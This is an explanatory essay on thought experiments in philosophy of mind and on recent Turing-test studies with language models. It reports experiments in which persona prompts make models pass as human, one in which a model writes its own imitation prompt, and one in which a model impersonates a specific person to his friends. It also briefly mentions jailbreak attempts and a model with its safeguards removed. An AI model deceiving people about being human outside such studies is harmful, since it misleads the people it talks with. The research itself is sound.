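# Philosophy of mind thought experiments that language models have turned into experiments

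## What it means to run a thought experiment

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test whether a general claim is true. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space has no edge by imagining someone who stands at the supposed edge and throws a spear. If the spear flies on, there is space beyond, and if it bounces back, there is a wall beyond, which itself takes up space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996, revised 2023) uses this example to identify the usual steps: picture a situation, let it run or do something to it, see what happens, and draw a conclusion. The example also shows how the method can go wrong. Lucretius had not considered that three-dimensional space could be finite and still have no edge, as a circle is finite and has no end.

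Philosophers of mind rely heavily on imagined cases. Five of these cases now have some counterpart that researchers can run on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) or another neural network.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge trades typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He used it to defend the idea that a machine could think.

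In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a man who cannot read Chinese follows a rulebook to answer notes in Chinese, and his answers are so good that people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle used the case to argue that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

In a thought experiment Frank Jackson published in 1982, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something. Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts.

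The inverted spectrum goes back to John Locke, who wondered in 1690 whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the colour that a marigold produces in another's, without either man ever finding out. Locke thought the question mattered little, but twentieth-century philosophers used it to argue against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role.

In Donald Davidson's swampman thought experiment (1987), lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson, which walks home and chats with his friends. Davidson used the case to defend the view that words and thoughts get their meaning from a history, which the copy lacks.

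### From a case to a verdict

Suppose a woman looks at a station clock that reads ten past four. It is ten past four, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most people's verdict on this case is that she does not know the time, although her belief is true and she has a good reason for it. That verdict refutes the general claim that knowledge is true belief with a good reason behind it. Edmund Gettier published cases of this pattern in 1963, and philosophers very quickly accepted that the old definition had failed.

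The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this pattern a "necessity refuter", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It challenges a claim of the form "necessarily, every A is a B" by presenting an A that is not a B. Most of the five scenarios fit. For example, Searle's opponent holds that, necessarily, whatever runs the right program understands, and the man in the room runs the program without understanding. Turing's game is the exception because it proposes a test and doesn't try to refute a claim.

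The scenario in a thought experiment only has to be possible, so it matters how anyone can tell whether it is. Cooper's *Thought Experiments* (2005) proposes that a scenario is possible if the thinker can build a consistent mental model of it, and impossible if no consistent model can be built. This test is harder to apply than it sounds, because people can easily overlook a contradiction in a scenario they have described only in outline.

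Philosophers also disagree about what a thought experiment is. John Norton holds that it is an argument with narrative detail added. James Robert Brown holds that a few thought experiments give direct insight into nature, without new data or derivation from old data. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) adopts Norton's view, and its criteria for judging a thought experiment include validity (the conclusion follows from the premises) and soundness (the premises are also true). Norton's view is useful even to someone who doubts that it is the whole truth, because it lets them go through the argument's premises and ask which ones an experiment could test.

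### Four terms

Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Similarly, anything that turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it warms up is a thermostat, whether it uses a metal strip or a chip. On this view, pain is whatever state injury typically causes and that in turn causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. A silicon machine could then be in pain if something in it played that role.

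Physicalism is the view that all facts, including facts about experience, are physical facts. A physicalist thinks, for example, that all the physical facts about a person's brain and body together settle whether their head hurts. Many people hold both views, though neither entails the other.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. One quale is the way coffee smells to a person, as distinct from the compounds a chemist can list in its aroma.

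Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it has no special connection to intending. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk, but most people would judge that a coffee stain that happens to form the same shape is not about anything.

### How a language model produces a word

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to converse. The network is a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains the mechanism for philosophers, and its basic outline still holds.

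Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-4's software cut "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In training, the network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats the process on more text. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had 70 billion parameters in its largest version and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The parameters come to encode rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of France because these help with prediction, without anyone entering them by hand.

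A network at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Engineers make it conversational by training it further on example dialogues and rewarding replies that human or automatic graders prefer.

To produce a word, the network turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of calculation. A step called self-attention lets the vector for each token take in information from other tokens. For instance, the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" stands for. The network then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the following token.

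Much of the philosophical interest is in the vectors in the middle of the network. An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside a network that carries information the network uses. An early example came from Word2Vec, a small network from 2013 that learned one vector per word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". A network can carry information without using it, so researchers check the two separately. They can train a simple classifier to read the information off the activity, which tests whether it is there, and they can alter the activity and see whether the output changes to match, which tests whether the network uses it.

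A text-only model is a language model that has received no images, sound or other sensory input. Most leading models now take images as well, so anyone who wants to know what can be learned from words alone has to choose a model carefully.

Millière and Buckner remark that GPT-4 could seem like "a thought experiment come to life" to philosophers who had thought about artificial intelligence for years. They had in mind a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for a person by looking up answers somebody wrote in advance. They think language models do more than look up answers, but they treat the question as empirical.

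### Four ways an experiment can bear on a scenario

A thought experiment usually rests on several premises of different sorts, and an experiment may test one of them but not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes to sceptics that the results of philosophical thought experiments "cannot be even approximately tested", which seems too strong as a blanket statement.

Sometimes experimenters stage the imagined scenario itself. Suppose a couple disagree about whether their dog would bark if a stranger came in at night, so they ask a colleague the dog has never met to let himself in at three in the morning. The case they watch is almost the same as the one they imagined. They may still disagree about how to interpret the result, for example if the dog wags its tail.

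An experiment can also test a factual premise. For example, a host might argue that serving cheap wine from an expensive bottle is pointless because the guests would taste the difference. A blind tasting can test whether they would. If they can't tell the wines apart, the host's argument fails, but the tasting doesn't show whether the trick would be dishonest.

Building an analogue means making something that shares some features with the scenario and lacks others. A fire drill has the real stairs and the real crowd, but no smoke and no fear. If the building empties in four minutes, that is evidence about a real fire only so far as smoke and fear would not change much, and the drill itself cannot show this. Any argument from an analogue needs a further argument about the missing features. (One experiment can stand in more than one of these relations: the drill is an analogue of a fire and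 a direct test of whether the back door opens.)

An experiment can also fail to settle a premise because the premise concerns what a word means or what is possible. Two friends argue about whether one of them "walked home" after taking a taxi for the last mile. The phone's location log gives the distance to the metre, but this doesn't settle the argument because they never disagreed about the distance. Evidence can settle a claim about possibility, but only by showing that something is possible. A woman who lived to 122 proves that people can live past 120, but no register of deaths, however long, proves that nobody could live to 200. A laboratory can therefore show that a scenario is possible by producing it, but failure to produce it does little to weaken a necessity refuter.

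### The proposal to simulate the cases

*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes running philosophers' thought experiments in software instead of imagining them. The method is to build agents with simulated senses and limbs, place them in a simulated world, and run the simulation.

They give three main reasons for using simulations. First, they take from Timothy Williamson the complaint that imagined cases are sketchy. Readers fill the gaps with whatever their own theories suggest, whereas a programmer has to write the details down. Second, a simulation gives the researcher a full view of what is in the agent's head, what is in the world, and how the two connect. Third, it lets researchers study minds and worlds that do not exist, such as a world with different gravity or one where objects change their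 appearance at arbitrary moments.

Oved and colleagues' worked example involves two simulated toddlers, Abby and Billy, who hear coyotes howling at night. Each opens a mental file for the unknown monster. The next day Abby sees coyotes at a zoo, takes them for a sweet kind of dog, and opens another file, so she now has two files for one kind of animal. Later she sees wolves on television and puts them in the zoo file, which now covers two kinds. Oved and colleagues say that whether Abby has the concept of a coyote is not worth settling, because once a researcher can list her files and what causes them, there is nothing more to explain. They do not report running the simulation.

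Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, already wrote of "computational thought experiments", and argued that armchair guesses are unreliable when many parts interact. For example, three simple rules for how each simulated bird responds to its nearest neighbours produce a lifelike flock, which nobody could have been sure of without running them. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2020), in *The Computational Philosophy*, list six uses of thought experiments and claim that simulation can do better at all of them except drawing out moral intuitions. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's model of a city, in which residents move only if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own type. On average, three-quarters of a resident's neighbours end up being of the same type as the resident.

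This is good evidence about flocks and cities, but it applies less well to the philosophy of mind, where the scenario often contains one person in one room. It is easy to predict what Searle's man will write on his slips of paper but hard to say whether he understands it, and more computing power does not obviously help with that. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman concede that simulations "almost never answer philosophical questions by themselves".

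The most serious objection is that a simulation is connected to reality only through a model, to which real objects may or may not correspond, whereas in a real experiment the experimenter acts physically on the thing under study (Buzzoni 2025, *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge*). Abby opens a second file because somebody wrote an agent that opens a file for every animal it takes to be new. Running her would show what follows from that design, but not whether children have it. Buzzoni discusses empirical thought experiments and sets philosophical ones aside, but the objection looks at least as damaging to the philosophical ones, since it is far from clear what measurement could check the model.

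A related worry is that builders can keep adjusting a robot until it does what they set out to show. Dennett (1995) noticed this in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, an essay about a humanoid robot. He still preferred robots to pure imagination, because in the cases philosophers imagine, "the sun always shines, the batteries never go dead".

Language models are an awkward case in this debate. Oved and colleagues exclude them from the minds worth studying because, they argue, a language model does not treat its text as coming from anything outside itself. That is a claim about what happens inside the network, and they offer little direct evidence for it. Buzzoni's objection applies less to a language model than to Abby. The model is a real object that experimenters can act on, and it can surprise the people who built it because nobody wrote its answers by hand. The objection applies again when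 someone treats the model as a stand-in for Searle's man or for Mary, because the experiment is then an analogue and its author has to say which features match.

Even a result that everyone accepts may be hard to interpret. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) warned in *Simulation Models as Opaque Thought Experiments* that running a simulation, unlike working through a good thought experiment, does not show why it turned out as it did. Buzzoni replies that this is a matter of degree, and that a very simple simulation can be clearer than some of Einstein's thought experiments. That is fair, but a network with 70 billion parameters is far from simple, and researchers who get a striking answer from one will usually need more experiments to find out what produced it.

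## The Turing test: do language models pass it?

Turing's game is the easiest of the five scenarios to stage as described, because it needs only two people, a machine and a way to pass typed messages between rooms. Several groups have staged it with language models and got opposite results. They used different models and judges, and they disagreed about the rules.

### The rules of 1950

Turing first described the game with only human players. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who knows them only as X and Y and exchanges written messages with both. The judge must then decide which one is the man. The man tries to mislead the judge, while the woman tries to help, although he can copy almost anything she says to prove who she is.

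Turing then asked whether, if a machine took the man's part, the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. The machine therefore passes if it fools the judge about as often as men do. If men succeed in half of their games, the machine has to succeed in about half of its own. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues score the game this way in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), following the philosopher Jack Copeland.

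Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This forecast is often mistaken for the test's pass mark. A machine that fools the judge in 30% of games fulfils the prediction, but it fails the test if men fool the judge in 50%.

Turing did not fix the length of a game or the number of games, and readers still argue about whether the machine should pretend to be a woman, as the man did, or just a human being. Most experimenters choose the second. In 1952 he added that the judges should not be experts on machines, and he described another version in which a jury questions one contestant at a time. He also guessed that no machine would pass for at least 100 years.

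### Attempts before 2025

The first well-known conversational program was ELIZA (1966), which imitated a psychotherapist by spotting key words and turning the user's statements back into questions. In 1972 physicians had trouble telling transcripts of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from transcripts of a person. The Loebner Prize, a competition that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any program that convinced half of its judges, but no program ever won the medal. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. The organisers had mistaken Turing's prediction for his pass mark, and the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse its odd English. Language models then did better in two-party tests, where the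 judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Human or Not, an online game with two-minute chats and more than 1.5 million players. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games where the partner was a bot. In a 2024 test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans 67% of the time.

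A two-party test is probably easier for the machine than a three-party one, because the judge has no real person to compare it with and a trusting judge can call everybody human. In the three-party game, one of the two participants being judged is always the machine, so even a trusting judge has to choose. When other researchers gave older language models three-party tests, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

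### The San Diego games

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the three-party game with newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The 284 participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify.

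The judge chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed would not give it away. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which one was human, rated their confidence in the choice and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and a typical game contained eight messages.

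The machines were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1 (the version with 405 billion parameters), GPT-4o and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 one of two prompts. In the shorter one, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it the rules of the game, recent news and, for the student games, the current list of psychology courses. The other prompt added a persona, instructing the model to play someone young and introverted who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best, so a persona prompt written without such testing might do worse.

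They measured each machine's win rate, which is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
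| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people it competed against, and the difference was statistically significant in both groups. Without the persona, the same model won only 36% of its games, which was still above the threshold in Turing's prediction.

Someone might object that the prompt passed the test, and that a person wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind. People wrote all of ELIZA's behaviour by hand, for example, and a language model with no prompt would fail trivially because it would admit to being an AI. Their reply seems right, since the system that passed included the prompt, but it is less clear how much of the achievement belongs to the model. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen distinguishes the ability to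 appear human from the ability to work out what that would take, and doubts that the models had much of the second.

### Why a 50% result needs a control

If judges pick the machine as the human half the time, they may be unable to tell it from a person, or they may be bored or choosing at random to get course credit. We can't tell which from the 50% win rate alone.

A 2020s experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as a check on the judges. ELIZA is easy to recognise, so judges should identify it unless they are guessing. They did so in 77% of games, which means that they could tell a person from a machine when the difference was obvious.

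ELIZA's 23% win rate limits how many of the judgments could have been guesses. Judges who guess pick ELIZA half the time, so even if all the others recognised it every time, at most 46% of the judgments were guesses. If 46% of the judgments about GPT-4.5 were guesses as well, they would supply 23 of its 73 percentage points. The other 50 points would have to come from the 54% of games with attentive judges, who would have chosen GPT-4.5 about 93% of the time. Inattention therefore can't explain the result, and if anything it made the model look less convincing than it was.

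The true rate of guessing was probably well below 46%, because many people who chose ELIZA as the human had a reason. One thought that an AI would not be so rude. ELIZA conversed badly, which made it seem unlike the helpful assistants that judges expected.

The evidence for LLaMa-3.1 is weaker. The claim that it passed is based on finding no significant difference from 50%, which doesn't show that there was no difference. Students chose it as the human in 49 of 108 games, and with so few games the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's result was well above 50%, so it doesn't have this problem.

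One objection to the result is that a judge who picks the machine as the human 73% of the time is in a sense telling the two apart, but attaching the wrong labels. Jones and Bergen answer that people also vary in how human they seem in a chat, so two people would probably not split the votes evenly either. Turing's wording supports their answer, since he asked only how often the judge decides wrongly. Jones and Bergen add that the human players might have matched the model if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

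### What the judges asked

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In San Diego, judges made small talk in 61% of games, such as questions about the other party's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited style of writing (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), and some could only say that a choice felt right.

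Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, but few did either. Perhaps those judges were more skilful in general. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked badly, which makes sense because models are trained on so much writing about both. Judges were also more accurate when they decided that the other party was human because it did not know something. To pass as human, a modern model has to hide how much it knows, a difficulty Turing partly foresaw when he had his imagined machine give a wrong answer to a sum.

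Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no better than other judges at spotting the machine. Students spotted each machine more often than online participants did. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they could also draw on shared knowledge of their campus.

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online participants, who had to talk for 15 minutes, to see whether five minutes was too short. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. LLaMa-3.1 had won 65% of its five-minute games against online participants, so the extra ten minutes may have helped judges a little, but they still did no better than chance against it. The students, who had been the better judges, did not take part in the longer games.

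### The Christchurch games

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They thought earlier experimenters had departed from Turing's instructions, particularly by limiting the time, so they tried to follow those instructions as closely as possible. They therefore also ran the game between a man and a woman, which Jones and Bergen had replaced with a fixed benchmark of 50%.

Participants came to the university and sat in separate rooms. The judge had two laptops, one for each conversation, and no time limit. To give a verdict, the judge stuck a note on each laptop and left the room. After exclusions, there were 37 games with a machine and 37 with a man and a woman.

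In the games between people, 16 of the 37 judges (43%) identified the man correctly, and the men fooled the other 21. Chance could explain a split this close to even. GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one of 37 judges, so it failed badly by Turing's own criterion.

There are four obvious differences between the two experiments that might explain this: the model, the prompt, the time limit and the judges.

The model probably matters a great deal. GPT-4-Turbo came out in late 2023, more than a year before GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen's figures for GPT-4o, a slightly later model than GPT-4-Turbo, also suggest this. Judges identified GPT-4o, which had no persona prompt, in 79% of games, with only five minutes per game. The gap between 79% and the 97% in Christchurch is much easier to explain than the gap between 97% and the 27% of games in which judges identified GPT-4.5.

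The prompt may explain much of what remains. Temtsin and colleagues instructed the model to be a student at the University of Canterbury, to answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors. Formal English with mistakes is an odd way for a student to chat, and San Diego judges mentioned writing style most. The prompt also asked the model to pause before answering. A language model can't pause just by producing text, so unless other software slowed the replies, their speed may have revealed that it was a machine.

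Temtsin and colleagues would not see a livelier prompt as an improvement. They compare the slangy young persona in Jones and Bergen's earlier work to Eugene Goostman, and suspect that such characters pass by lowering the judge's expectations. Their suspicion has some merit, but in the three-party game the judge compares the character with a real person who is trying to be recognised as human. The man in Turing's original game was also free to use any trick he could think of.

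They put more weight on time. Only 4 of their 74 games finished within five minutes, and the games with a machine lasted 14 minutes on average. But two models passed in the longer San Diego games, which were about the same length. In the Christchurch data, judges were no more accurate in longer games than in shorter ones, although this is weak evidence because only one judge in the machine games made a mistake. It may still help judges to stop when they feel sure rather than when a clock runs out.

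The judges were also different. In Christchurch they were mostly students in a supervised room trying to find a fellow student, and they could ask about local life. The San Diego students had a similar advantage, and the machines' win rates against them were 6 to 21 percentage points lower than against online participants. Better judges could explain a difference of that size, but not a drop from 73% to 3%.

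The older model and the stiff prompt are together probably enough to explain most of the disagreement, but neither group varied all four factors one at a time. A later test in Finland, which removed the time limit for a newer model, helps settle the question.

### Finnish, with no time limit

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected their model to fail and registered that prediction before they began. Language models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The games also had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

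Thirty-six people completed the test against ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. A judge typed a question, the software sent it to a person and to the model, and both answers appeared together, so response times gave no clue. The software also instructed the model to match the length of the person's answer. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong, and three were too uncertain to count either way.

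The model wrote its own persona prompt. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the description of the experiment that human players received and asked it to write instructions for a convincing imitator. They added only the rule about length. This weakens Bergen's suspicion that models need a person to tell them what looks human, though his remark may well have been true of GPT-4.5, the older model used in San Diego.

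The study is small, and it had no equivalent of ELIZA to show that the judges could recognise a machine. Some indirect evidence suggests that they were not merely guessing. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 judgments by the kind of clue the judge relied on, and scored each kind by subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones and dividing by the total. Pure guessing would give a score near zero for every kind. Judgments based on language, such as slang, typing errors or missing commas, scored −0.35, which means they were usually wrong. Judgments based on the known habits and limits of language models scored 0.29, although that figure fell just short of statistical significance.

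Judges tended to treat colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author. In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended early exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other was looser and used more slang. The judge chose the second as human because it had a missing comma and colloquial word forms, but a model can produce both if prompted to.

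### Speaking aloud, and imitating a friend

All these games use text, as Turing intended, so that the judge can't go by voice or appearance. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) used speech instead in *Human or Machine?*, and the machines did much worse.

One study tested nine systems that take in speech and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with them in a studio, usually lasting 20 to 60 seconds. Then 397 people listened to recordings online and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine, making 2,968 judgments in all. Listeners took the systems for humans between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They took real people for humans 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

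Li and colleagues had already thrown out recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI, so the true rates might be even lower. Raters scored the systems close to people on logic and on remembering what had been said. The systems were recognizable mainly by their voices, which had regular rhythm, misplaced stress and a lack of "um"s and breaths. The judgments date from before mid-September 2025, so the systems are now more than a year old. Besides adding sound, the test differed from Turing's game because listeners could not ask questions and heard only one conversation at a time.

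Wellyanto and colleagues also made the text game harder. In their Personal Imitation Game, the machine has to pass for a particular person in front of people who know that person, in this case the paper's lead author. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search 434,085 messages from a decade of his chats. Its prompt included a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. The 20 judges were friends and colleagues who had known him for between two and 13 years. The researchers didn't tell them until afterwards that one of the players was a machine. When asked just before they learned this, six said they had suspected it.

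In ten games the system competed against one of the author's friends, who was also pretending to be him, and judges chose the system in seven. In another 20 games it competed against the author himself, and judges chose the real man in 13. With so few games, neither result can be distinguished from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. When 30 other people played the game among themselves, judges found the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. Even friends who know one another well find it hard to recognise each other from ten minutes of typing.

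Those who noticed something wrong with the system mostly complained that it overdid the imitation. It used too many emojis, and it used one of the author's favourite phrases at the start of a conversation, though he usually saves it for the end. Another friend insulted it and became suspicious when it did not push back.

### Machines as judges

"Indistinguishable" always means indistinguishable to somebody. Two studies have given the job of judging to software, and it often does better than people.

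In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, such as captioning a picture, saying the first word that comes to mind and holding a conversation. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Most of these tests were quite different from Turing's game, because the judge looked at one finished answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

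People were poor at telling human contributions from machine ones. In conversations, they recognised 66% of human contributions and 47% of machine contributions, an average of about 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* reports that on word association, a classifier identified 91% of the machine's answers, compared with 47% for people.

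The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who had no such training. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as human judges saw in a separate experiment with feedback, people did better on captions, the classifier still did better on word association, and the two did about as well as each other on conversation. A classifier also did slightly worse than people at recognising conversation from a chatbot that was not in its training data.

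The same study included a live three-party game. Judges detected GPT-3.5 every time, partly because it sometimes identified itself as an AI. They made mistakes with a version of LLaMA-3 that had its safeguards switched off, but fewer as the conversation got longer. The outcome again depended on the model and its setup.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego games and used software to identify which conversation in each pair was with the human. The original judges had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, GPT-5.5 in 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, in 89%. The transcripts therefore contained evidence that the judges had missed. Jones and Bergen's result shows that ordinary people could not use that evidence in the time they had, but it does not show that the model wrote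 just like a person.

Some of the things that fooled people also fooled the language models. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 96% to 59% when the machine in the transcript had used the persona prompt. GPTZero's score hardly changed, since it measures how statistically predictable the words are and is little affected by the character who is supposed to be speaking. It did much worse on ELIZA, at 59%, presumably because ELIZA's canned sentences don't resemble a language model's output. Both language models recognised ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have seen similar output in training, so it is uncertain how well they would do against machines as new as themselves.

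### The version nobody has passed yet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They staked $10,000 each and wrote far stricter rules than Turing's. Three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seemed, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. None of the experiments described here meets those terms, so they do not settle the bet, and the deadline is three years away.

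Language models have passed the short, typed, three-party version of the Turing test, with non-specialist judges, a suitable persona prompt and a pass mark of 50%. GPT-4.5's result is the strongest evidence, and the longer games and those in Finnish make it hard to attribute that result to hurried judges or to the use of English. Turing's prediction has also come true, though later than he expected. Whether passing shows that a machine thinks is a separate question.

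It is less certain that language models meet Turing's own standard, which is to fool the judge as often as men do. Only Temtsin and colleagues measured how often men fool the judge, and the model they compared with that figure failed. If their figure of 57% also held in San Diego, GPT-4.5 would have passed comfortably and LLaMa-3.1 would have come within a percentage point of it, but men in San Diego might fool judges more or less often than men in Christchurch. To settle the question, someone would have to run both games with the same judges and a model at least as good as GPT-4.5.

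## What passing the Turing test shows about thinking

In San Diego, judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a person usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human. To conclude that GPT-4.5 thinks, we need a premise that connects passing the test with thinking. Readers have found three different ones in Turing's paper: that passing is what thinking means, that passing is strong evidence of thinking, and that the test replaces the question of whether machines think.

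### Definition, evidence or replacement

Some people, including Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, have taken the Turing test as a definition of thinking. If they are right, GPT-4.5 thinks because it passed, and it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed really thinks.

Turing's text doesn't support reading his test as a definition of thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asks whether a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would think and still fail the test, which would be impossible if thinking meant passing it. Jack Copeland points out in his introduction to the paper that Turing said in 1952 he was not trying to give a definition.

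The evidence reading has more support. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. In reply, Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks why the poem compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use oral exams like this to find out whether a student understands something or has merely memorised it. Turing adds that we can't feel other people's thoughts either, so we normally rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

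The replacement reading fits the text best. Turing writes, "I shall replace the question by another", and calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". His new question is whether some imaginable digital computer would do well in the game. But he concedes that he can't drop the old question entirely, because people will disagree about whether the new one is a proper substitute. The oral exam is part of his case that it is. So the replacement reading depends partly on the evidence reading, since few people would accept the substitute if success in the game had nothing to do with thought.

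How strong the evidence is depends on how easily a machine could pass without thinking. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the pass = odds before × (chance that a thinking machine passes ÷ chance that an unthinking machine passes)

Suppose someone starts out 10% confident that a machine thinks, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a thinking machine would pass 80% of the time and an unthinking one 8% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by ten and raises their confidence to about 53%. If an unthinking machine would instead pass 40% of the time, a pass raises their confidence to only about 18%.

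### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass the Turing test every time without thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had published the basic idea in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

A team of programmers first lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, taking turns and writing one sentence at a time. The list is finite because people can type only so much in that time. The programmers keep the conversations in which the second party's replies all make sense. To make the replies convincing, they write them as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

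When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that start with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine gives a sensible answer to anything the judge types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that we can't judge how well the man plays from his brilliant moves.

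Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, knowing what a machine would say in every possible conversation would not be enough to tell whether it is intelligent, so adding more or better questions to the test would not help.

The table would be enormous. Block assumes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

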